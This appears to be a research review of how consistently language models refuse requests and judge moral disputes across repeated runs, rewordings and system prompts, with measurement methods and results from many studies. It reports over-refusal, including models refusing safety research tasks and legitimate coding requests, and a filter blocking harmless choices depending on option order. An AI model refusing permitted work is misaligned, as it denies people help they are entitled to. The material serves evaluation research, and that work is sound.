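# Consistency of language model refusals and moral judgments across samples and prompts

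## How one model can answer the same question differently, and how this is measured

Developers train large language models to help with most requests and refuse some, and many people also ask them for moral advice, such as who was wrong in a quarrel. A model does not always give the same answer to the same question. It may refuse a request on one run and help on the next, or blame one person in a dispute and then the other. This variation matters for safety testing because testers who ask each question only once may record an answer the model rarely gives. It also matters because companies run many copies of one model at once.

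In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent a small, freely downloadable model the same request for a passage from a copyrighted work 20 times, varying only the settings that govern randomness. The model refused in 10 runs, gave limited help with caveats in 7 and complied in 3.

Copies that answer differently in this record could have different values, much as 20 officials might differ in conscience. Or all the copies could share one disposition, here a tendency to refuse about half the time, with each run drawing a single answer from it. Which explanation is right affects the argument that seizing power is hard because it needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse. To decide between them, we need to know where the variation comes from and how large it is.

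### How a model produces an answer

A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. A company can run many copies of the same weights at once. Each run, together with the text it works from, is an instance. That text includes the conversation so far, any stored memory and usually a system prompt, a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Two instances with the same weights can therefore start from different text.

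A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to draw the next token at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One complete answer drawn this way is called a sample. Early draws can matter a great deal because every later token depends on the text before it. For example, an answer that happens to open with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal.

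A setting called the temperature governs how much chance enters each draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model can open its answer only with an apology or an offer of help, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 1. The apology's probability rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.79 at 0.3. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the apology appears every time. The answers now agree, but the model's underlying probabilities are still split 60 to 40. Messing (2026) makes this point in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* against researchers who set the temperature to zero and report the result as certain.

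Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed and settings should produce the same answer, but Microsoft promises only a best effort in its developer documentation page *Reproducible output*.

Even at temperature zero, identical requests can produce different text. Thinking Machines' engineering article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it at that moment, and a change in batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen,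 and the answers diverge from there. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, are affected most, since a small early difference can change everything that follows.

A model can change the wording of its answer and still make the same decision. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its runs at temperature zero and found that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical character for character, but the label given to the response changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Those changes nearly cancelled out in the averages.

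Users of several recent models cannot set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that requests to Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 fail if they set the temperature to anything but its default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers must remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning cannot be turned off. Anyone testing these models must sample at the temperature the company chose, so results that depend on varying the temperature come from older or smaller systems.

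Randomness in choosing tokens changes the final answer much more often in some models than in others. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models multiple-choice knowledge questions ten times each and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with 7 or 8 billion weights were consistent on 53% to 79% of the questions, while three with 50 to 80 billion were consistent on 96% to 99%. The questions were factual and the models are now old, so these figures don't measure moral consistency in current systems. But they are a good reason not to infer how large models behave from small ones.

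### Four sources of variation

The blog post *An AI Odyssey Part 2 Prompting Peril* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same technical question, whether a certain programming interface could be made to reason more. One got a no, and the other got a yes with directions. The post lists differences in wording, custom instructions and conversation history as possible causes, and chance could also explain the result. A single pair of answers isn't enough to identify the cause. Studies that try to identify it have to vary one factor at a time.

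*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Its design helps distinguish four sources of variation.

Even when the prompt stays the same, a model's answers can differ because of random sampling. This variation is the noise floor, and any other effect must exceed it to mean much.

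Researchers can also test consistency by changing a prompt's wording while keeping its meaning the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva deleted one sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added a morally irrelevant sentence. If the verdict changes more often than expected from the noise floor, the model is reacting to something that should not affect its judgment.

Other edits add morally relevant information. In one version the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, and in another the opposing party has a history of the same behaviour. Such facts would give a human judge reason to reconsider, so a changed verdict here is not a sign of inconsistency. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva group these edits under persuasion cues, along with lines whose moral relevance is less clear. For example, the narrator may add that everyone they spoke to took their side. This is weak evidence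 at best, and a model that changes its verdict may be weighing the testimony or going along with the user.

Finally, the model's role or instructions can change while the dispute stays the same. The researchers moved the instructions from the user's message into the system prompt, asked for the explanation before the verdict, or sent the story with no instructions. Companies change the role and instructions much more when they deploy a model as, say, a cautious medical assistant or a character in a game. They may intend instances with different instructions to give different answers.

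The boundaries between these sources are open to dispute, particularly for rewording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find it. That works for exam questions, but a moral dispute has no answer key, so someone has to judge whether two versions pose the same problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 altered disputes. Both found the core conflict intact in all of them, and 94% passed every check, including whether the text still read naturally. Their retellings from another point of view remain a difficult case. Changing "I" to "the main person" preserves the facts, but a story told by someone with a stake in it may deserve a different reading from one told by an onlooker.

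Messing instead treats a change of system prompt as one more variant of the prompt. This is reasonable for estimating the error in a benchmark score. It is less suitable for asking whether instances differ, because system prompts are one of the main ways deployed instances differ, and averaging over them would hide that difference.

### Separating sampling from wording

The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, splits the spread in a set of answers into parts with different causes. Let $Y$ equal 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it does anything else, and let $p_x$ be the probability that it refuses request $x$. Over a set of requests,

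$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_x(p_x) + \operatorname{E}_x[\,p_x(1-p_x)\,]$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}_x(p_x)$ measures how much the refusal probability $p_x$ varies across requests. The term $\operatorname{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)]$ is the variance from randomly sampling answers to the same request, averaged over requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same split to benchmark scores and calls the within-question variance "prediction noise".

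Two models that each refuse half of all requests can differ in how consistent they are. One might always refuse the same half of the requests and never refuse the rest, while the other might refuse every request with probability 0.5. The total variance is 0.25 for both, but it comes entirely from differences between requests in the first model and entirely from sampling in the second. The models look alike if each request is sent only once, but if each is sent twice, the first model never contradicts itself and the second does so half the time.

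Wang points out that this kind of repetition is rarely possible outside computing. People remember what they said before, and a patient cannot go back to being untreated, so researchers usually have to infer the within-question spread. With a language model, they can start again from an empty context as often as they like.

Rewording adds a third term. If $p_{xw}$ is the probability of refusal for wording $w$ of request $x$, and $p_x$ is now the average over wordings, then

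$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_x(p_x) + \operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_w(p_{xw})] + \operatorname{E}_{x,w}[\,p_{xw}(1-p_{xw})\,]$$

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another. The overall refusal rate is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each probability is 0.2 from the average, so wording accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the variance. Sampling accounts for the other 0.17, which is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5. Chance therefore produces about four fifths of the variance, even though rewording has a real effect.

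A researcher can separate the effect of wording from chance only by sampling each wording several times. With $K$ samples per wording, the variance in observed refusal rates across wordings is the true wording variance plus the sampling variance divided by $K$. In the example, one sample per wording gives 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21, about five times the true value of 0.04. Twenty samples give 0.04 + 0.0085 = 0.0485, which is close to the true value. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of their exam questions once, on models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and attributed up to half of a model's variance in correctness to harmless changes in the prompt. They call such figures an upper bound because variance measured from single runs also includes chance variation.

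Under this decomposition, two instances of a model with the same weights and context have the same $p_{xw}$, apart from rounding effects, so any difference between their answers comes from the sampling term. Instances with different system prompts or histories may also differ in $p_{xw}$.

### Measures of consistency

The flip rate is the most common measure. For $M$ prompts with $N$ answers each,

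$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of prompts whose } N \text{ labels are not all the same}}{M}$$

It is easy to understand and easy to misread, because it grows with $N$. If a model refuses a request with probability $p$ and complies otherwise, the chance of at least one flip among $N$ samples is one minus the chance that all are refusals or all are not:

$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

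If a model refuses a prompt 98% of the time, the chance of getting at least one non-refusal is about 10% in 5 independent samples and about 33% in 20, even though the model is the same.

| Probability of refusal | Flip in 2 samples | Flip in 5 samples | Flip in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 83% | 99.9% |

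Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only when the studies use the same number of samples. Some studies also define a flip differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count a flip when the verdict on an altered story differs from the most common verdict in three runs of the original, which is closer to comparing two answers than to checking whether any of twenty answers differs from the rest.

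Larsen's Safety Stability Index avoids part of the problem by asking how large the majority is. If $n_c$ of the $N$ answers to a prompt fall in category $c$ (refusal, partial help or compliance), then

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

The copyright request, refused in 10 of 20 samples, scores 0.50. A model that refuses 98% of the time scores about 0.98 with either 20 or 200 samples. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its index falls below 0.8, and acknowledges that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The index can also depend on the number of samples. When two categories are equally likely, the average index is 0.69 with five samples and 0.59 with twenty, because the larger category in a small sample tends to exceed half by chance.

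The index also ignores how the minority answers are spread. Normalized entropy takes in the whole distribution. With $K$ possible verdicts and a share $p_k$ of the answers going to verdict $k$,

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The result is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when they divide equally among the categories. The copyright request scores 0.91, with $K = 3$. Ten refusals and ten cases of partial help would score 0.63, although both sets of answers have a stability index of 0.50. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 15 samples of each of 200 disputes and used five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the model gives no verdict. With five categories, one answer that differs from the other fourteen produces an entropy of 0.15.

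Test-retest agreement is the simplest measure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered dispute three times and reported the share in which all three verdicts matched. If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them with probability $p$, the expected share is $p^3 + (1-p)^3$, or 94% when $p$ is 0.98. They used the rate at which a model disagreed with itself as the noise floor. This rate ranged from 4% to 13% depending on the model, so an edit that changes 7% or 8% of verdicts gives little evidence that the edit had an effect.

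None of these measures estimates the underlying disposition very precisely. For a true refusal rate $p$, the estimate from $N$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At $p = 0.7$ that is 0.20 with 5 samples and 0.10 with 20. Separating an instance that refuses 70% of the time from one that refuses 80% by two standard errors takes roughly 150 samples of each. Larsen set a less demanding target, the majority label over all 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one sample matched that label on 92.5% of prompts, three samples on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. The majority label is useful to a tester who needs to know what a model usually does. It is less useful for judging whether copies of a model would answer alike, because a request refused 11 times in 20 gets the same label as one refused every time.

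### Labels, judges and false flips

All of these measures depend on how answers are labeled, and researchers disagree about whether a hedged or partial answer is a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology prompts and found a refusal rate of 30.2% when only direct and indirect refusals counted, and 47.3% when non-responses and partial help were included. Flip rates also depend on the definition. Across the four small models Larsen tested, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three categories, 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

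A refusal may also come from outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three layers: a classifier that screens the request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished answer. On one test of needless refusals, a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself declined a further 6.2%, so the classifier caused nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals. Anthropic also describes safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 that check both the request and the answer as it is generated. A change from helping to refusing may therefore come from a classifier rather than the model.

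Since the studies involve tens of thousands of answers, researchers usually have another language model, the judge, assign the labels. To see how reliable a judge is, they compare it with a second judge or with people. Raw agreement flatters the judges when one label dominates, because two judges who both say "refusal" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

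$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its labels at random but kept the same proportion of each. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. The Llama judge labelled 87% of the answers refusals and the Claude judge 80%, so by chance they would both label 0.87 × 0.80 = 0.70 of the answers refusals, and would agree on 0.712 across all three categories. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is much lower, at (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

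Human annotators also disagree about verdicts. When two annotators sorted free-form moral advice into the five verdicts used by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, their kappa was 0.57. It rose to 0.76 only when the choice was reduced to whether the narrator was to blame.

Mistakes by the judge can look exactly like inconsistency in the model. If a model refuses a request every time and a judge mislabels 2% of answers at random, about 10% of sets of 5 answers will show a flip, and about 33% of sets of 20. A model that complies 2% of the time would produce the same figures under a perfect judge, so the labels alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. A judge that applies a steady rule can also produce flips. If a model's answers to a request all sit near the border between refusal and partial help, small differences in phrasing will move them back and forth across it while the help offered hardly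 changes.

Larsen caught some of the judge's random errors by comparing the labels it gave to identical answers. At temperature zero, some prompts produced five answers that matched character for character, so any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The judge labeled identical answers differently for 1 prompt of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero were false. The true number may be higher, since this check can't detect errors on prompts whose answers differed slightly. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably increased the errors.

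Another check is to keep only the answers on which both judges agree. This lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models whose answers both judges had labelled. Larsen warns against treating the difference as a measure of judge error, because the filter can keep mistakes that both judges make and remove answers that really were borderline. Still, the flip rate remains substantial after filtering, so judge error does not fully explain the instability.

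Messing measured the influence of judges more directly, using three judges and 141 answers that models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 gave to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety score, and disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. Variation between repeats of the same judgment contributed less than 0.5%, because it averages out over many answers, though it can be large for a single answer. Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each.

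## Refusals when the same request is repeated

Larsen's study, which appeared in December 2025 and was revised in October 2026, measures how often small models reverse their refusals. Four freely downloadable models with 7 to 12 billion weights received 876 direct requests for harmful help from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for 70,080 answers in all. The study used no system prompt, so all instances of a model started from the same text.

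Most requests got the same label (refusal, partial help or compliance) all 20 times, but 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one label. For 6.7% to 12.0% of requests, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers, below the stability threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Average stability index | Requests with a flip | Requests below 0.8 | Share of answers that were refusals |
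|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Four models are too few to show a trade-off between stability and caution. The first version of the study suggested one because Gemma was both the most stable model and the one that refused least. Llama refused almost as rarely as Gemma but flipped on about 50% more requests.

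A single sample from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label for that request 92.5% of the time, so a tester who made each request once would misjudge the model's usual decision on about one request in thirteen.

These figures pool four temperatures. Larsen also compared the five answers at each temperature separately, so that only the seed varied. Averaged over the four models, the share of requests with a flip rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority of five on 98.7% of requests at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. The model's dispositions need not have changed, since a low temperature hides a split in its probabilities.

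### Which requests are unstable

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. In the analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests (about 100) were unstable, meaning they fell below the 0.8 threshold, compared with 14.3% of all 876 requests (about 125). Copyright requests therefore made up 13% of the test but roughly 80% of the unstable requests. The 80% figure is approximate because the counts for the separate categories add up to more than 125. If it is about right, only about 3% of the other 764 requests were unstable. Requests about self-harm or hacking were far more stable than those about copyright.

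A plausible reason for the difference is that some requests are easier to answer in part than others. Quoting two lines of a song is usually harmless and reproducing all of it usually isn't, so refusing, quoting a little and quoting everything can each seem reasonable. One copyright request got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. A request for bank fraud instructions leaves less room for a partial answer.

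The wording of a request also partly predicted how stable the answers would be. In the first version of the study, answers were slightly more stable for requests with words such as "bomb" or "kill" and slightly less stable for requests of several sentences. Larsen trained a simple classifier on surface features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms. Given one stable and one unstable request, it picked out the unstable one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copyright requests may account for part of this pattern, since a request for lyrics seldom contains an alarming word.

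These small models were inconsistent mainly on requests where the right response is debatable, so the headline flip rate is a poor guide to how a group of instances would split between refusing and complying with a plainly harmful request.

### How many flips are reversals

Partial help has its own label in this study, so a flip can be a change to or from partial help as well as a change between full refusal and full compliance. The average flip rate is 24.9% with that separate label, 11.4% when partial help is counted as refusal and 17.8% when it is counted as compliance. Readers can work out from these three rates which labels occurred together.

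Merging partial help with refusal lowers the share of requests with inconsistent labels from 24.9% to 11.4%, so 13.5% of requests varied only between those two labels. Merging partial help with compliance instead lowers it to 17.8%, so 7.1% varied only between partial help and compliance. The remaining 4.3% of requests had at least one outright refusal and at least one full compliance among the 20 answers. Full compliance was uncommon, occurring at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%).

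The line between refusal and partial help is also where the judges disagreed most. The Llama and Claude judges, whose kappa was 0.62, gave different labels to 3,813 answers. In 1,580 of these, the Llama judge labeled the answer a refusal and the Claude judge labeled it partial help. Changing the judge moved Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate from 32% to 27.3% on the same answers.

Judge error can't explain every flip, but one request in twenty-five is a better estimate than one in four of how often these models actually switched between refusing and complying.

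All four models are also small, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion weights or more behave in the same way. When Pinhanez and colleagues repeated factual questions, larger models answered much more consistently, which gives some reason to expect that models of that size behave differently.

### Why refusals vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the models refused in some of their five answers but not in others for between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests, depending on the model. The seed should make no difference at this setting, because the software always takes the most likely token. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text all five times for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

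The likely cause is the rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced to changing batch sizes. CPUs and GPUs both have this problem, according to a passage from the Thinking Machines article that software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

The blog post *The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which researchers at Thinking Machines asked a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion weights to complete one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. When they replaced the arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

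Making a model repeat its output exactly slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running models on servers, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version. SGLang also lets the user fix the seed for each request, so that even answers sampled at a higher temperature can be reproduced. Fixing the seed doesn't make a test more representative, because a model that refuses a request half the time may refuse on every rerun with one seed and comply on every rerun with another.

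Responses with different wording often carry the same decision, so what matters is how often batching changes a refusal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion weights on the same prompts in batches of different sizes, at temperature zero. The labels assigned by automatic scoring changed in 0.51% of comparisons for safety prompts and 0.14% for questions that test knowledge and reasoning.

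Kadadekar then checked 63 candidate changes by hand and judged only 17 genuine. The rest were errors by the scoring software, such as treating a reworded refusal as a new decision. The corrected rate is roughly 0.16%, but it is uncertain because only one person checked the changes.

A larger comparison of 15 models found that decisions changed at rates from 0% to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed more under batching also tended to change their decisions more, with a correlation of 0.91. The type of safety training had no detectable association with the rate. This comparison relied on automatic scoring, so it may include many false changes like those in the first experiment.

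The direction of the changes was also inconsistent. Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. A separate test examined whether other users' requests in the same batch affect a model's answers, and 28 of the 31 changes there were towards the less safe answer. The test found no overall effect, but it could have detected only a shift of at least 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

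In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 comparisons that had shown a change, first with standard software and then with batch-invariant routines. The standard software produced 22 flips, and the batch-invariant routines produced none. For these three small models on this software, the order of arithmetic accounts for the flips.

Part of the gap between 0.16% and Larsen's 5% to 12% comes from how Larsen counted flips. Larsen recorded a flip if any one of five answers differed, which makes flips at least about twice as common as they would be between two answers. The count also includes changes between refusal and partial help, and some judge errors. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that setting the judge's temperature to zero does not by itself make safety grading reproducible. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports changed labels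 in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, which is between 0.16% and Larsen's range.

Rounding can flip an answer at temperature zero only if two tokens were almost equally likely at some point in it. A flip therefore shows that the model was close to evenly split at that point, not that instances on busy servers have different dispositions from instances on quiet ones.

### How the opening of an answer settles the rest

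Rounding and sampling each act on one token at a time, but they can change whether the model refuses, because the opening of an answer strongly constrains what follows. Few texts begin with an apology for being unable to help and then give the help, so once a model has written the apology, a refusal is by far the most probable continuation.

*SDialog* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for building and studying conversational agents, compared the first tokens a model was likely to produce for harmful and harmless requests. Refusals began with a small set of tokens, typically "I". Answers to harmless requests began in many different ways, and the most likely first token, "Here", had an average probability of 0.26.

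Researchers can estimate a model's refusal rate without generating any answers if the model exposes its token probabilities. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a measure that adds up the probabilities of typical refusal openings at the first token. This sum approximates the model's tendency to refuse the request, whereas a single sampled answer shows only whether it refused that time.

A small calculation shows how much of the variation one early choice can carry. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer opens with an apology, $a$ the probability of refusal after an apology, and $b$ the probability of refusal after any other opening. Then

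$$P(\text{refusal}) = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.04$. The model refuses 51% of the time, and the variance of its decision is 0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 0.25. Once the opening is known, the average remaining variance is 0.029. The opening therefore accounts for about 88% of the variance, although it may be a single token in an answer of several hundred. If $q$ were close to 0 or 1, as it seems to be for most of Larsen's requests, the same mechanism would produce few flips.

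A refusal's opening word may express a decision that the model had in effect already reached from the prompt. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 17 refusals by Qwen 2.5 7B, checking the leading candidate word after each of the model's 28 processing layers. "Sorry" became the leading candidate only at layer 22 or 23. According to the paper, this does not show where the decision arises.

Refusals are harder to predict in reasoning models because these models write a long passage of working before the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that such a model tends to open with a word like "Okay" whether or not it later refuses. In one example, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 at the final layer. The first word is therefore little help in predicting the outcome, and the decision must form later.

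In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters refuse. Each model wrote five passages of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and then five final answers from each passage. An automatic evaluator scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full and specific help).

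In all four models, scores varied much less among answers that shared the same reasoning passage than across all five passages. If the models had decided before reasoning, the scores would have varied as much within a passage as across them. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a passage was 0.003, so its decision was practically fixed once it had finished reasoning.

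Yamaguchi and colleagues then took prompts where the reasoning affected whether the model refused, cut the reasoning off after successive sentences, and had two of the models regenerate the rest. One was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The first sentence of its reasoning often settled its decision. It could refuse every time after one opening sentence and help nearly every time after another with almost the same meaning. GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety rules, settled on a decision more gradually.

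The gradual pattern is closer to what people mean by thinking a question over, and different passages might bring out different considerations. The abrupt pattern is harder to interpret as a difference in judgment between instances. In the Llama model, a chance difference in how the first sentence was phrased could lead one instance to refuse with several sentences of reasons and another to help without raising them, even though the contrast looks like a disagreement about values.

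### Evidence from frontier models

Few published evaluations report how often a frontier model changes its refusal decision when the same request is repeated. Developers and evaluators usually report the share of all requests a model refuses, which doesn't show how consistent the model is on any one request. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused safety research tasks, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seldom did.

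The clearest direct report is *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It states that the same request could produce different outcomes on different runs. In one case, the model declined to look for vulnerabilities in a project but later agreed, when an unrelated part of the project's setup had changed but the code had not. In another, it found serious memory bugs and refused to write a demonstration of them, but gave a different answer when the request was framed differently.

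Cloudflare's version of the model lacked the additional safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so these refusals probably came from the model itself. The report shows that a model near the frontier in spring 2026 could switch between refusing and complying, but it gives no counts, so the rate is unknown. Both of its worked examples also involve some change in framing or context.

*RefusalBench* provides data for a rough limit on how often two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, change their refusal decisions when a prompt is repeated. It gave each of 141 biology prompts to every model five times at a temperature of 0.7. It doesn't report how many prompts got mixed decisions from the same model, but the two Opus versions differed from each other in only 6 of 703 paired trials (0.9%).

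If the two models refuse a given prompt with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their answers are independent, the chance that one answer from each will differ is

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) = \frac{2p_1(1-p_1) + 2p_2(1-p_2)}{2} + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

The fraction on the right is the average chance that each model disagrees with itself across two runs. The squared term can't be negative, so this average can't exceed the disagreement between the models. Apart from sampling error, two runs of the same model therefore differed at most about 0.9% of the time on average. Refusals changed far more often between versions than between repeated runs. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differed in 113 of 703 trials, and Opus 4.7 was the one that refused in 112 of those.

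Several models were perfectly consistent on plainly dangerous requests. *RefusalBench* included 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse, again with five trials each. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6 and all four Claude models refused all 75 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times. Its three non-refusals are too few to cover all five trials of any prompt, so it must have flipped on one to three prompts. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model, refused only 8 times, which is not a multiple of five, so it must have flipped on at least one prompt.

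A model can also be consistent by never refusing. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) ran eight models five times on each of 20 cybersecurity challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-5.2 was the exception among mostly compliant models, refusing on 13% of the hard challenges.

The Claude models' stability on biology may come from a filter around the model. *RefusalBench* found that 99.8% of their refusals on the main prompts cited safety policy, and interprets this as a sign of a few standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. On the 15 dangerous prompts, all of the Claude refusals came back as filtered content. If one filter screens every instance, their refusals will agree even where the instances would have responded differently without it.

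A safety filter's refusals can depend on the order of the options in a prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason, and there were so many that the researchers left the model out of their main analysis. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 refused none of the calls. These figures don't measure repetition, because the prompt changed, but a tester who shuffled the options between runs could easily mistake the effect for randomness.

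Technical failures can also make refusals look random. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused at random in 42% of runs. The final version withdraws the figure because Anthropic's servers had run short of capacity and the draft had counted the failed calls as refusals.

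## Moral verdicts when a dilemma is repeated, reworded or retold

People who ask a model about a quarrel choose their own words, tell the story from their own side and ask for a ruling, advice or reassurance. Only some of these differences should affect a moral verdict, so researchers have to measure how often verdicts change and judge whether each change was reasonable.

### Early tests with artificial dilemmas

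In 2023, Nino Scherrer and colleagues surveyed the moral beliefs of language models with MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios with two possible actions each. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave models the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses who dies. He reported that most of them, like most people, preferred saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

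Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's test on Llama 2 7B and got nearly the same results. When they relabeled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed. The model tended to pick Case 1 with the first pair of labels and (B) with the second, whatever the options contained.

A model's tendency to pick one label should cancel out if each kind of victim appears equally often under both labels, but Takemoto's scenarios were unbalanced. The option that saved more people was labeled Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2, so a model that always picked Case 1 would seem to favor saving more people. It would also seem to favor pets over humans, because the option that saved pets was usually Case 1 too.

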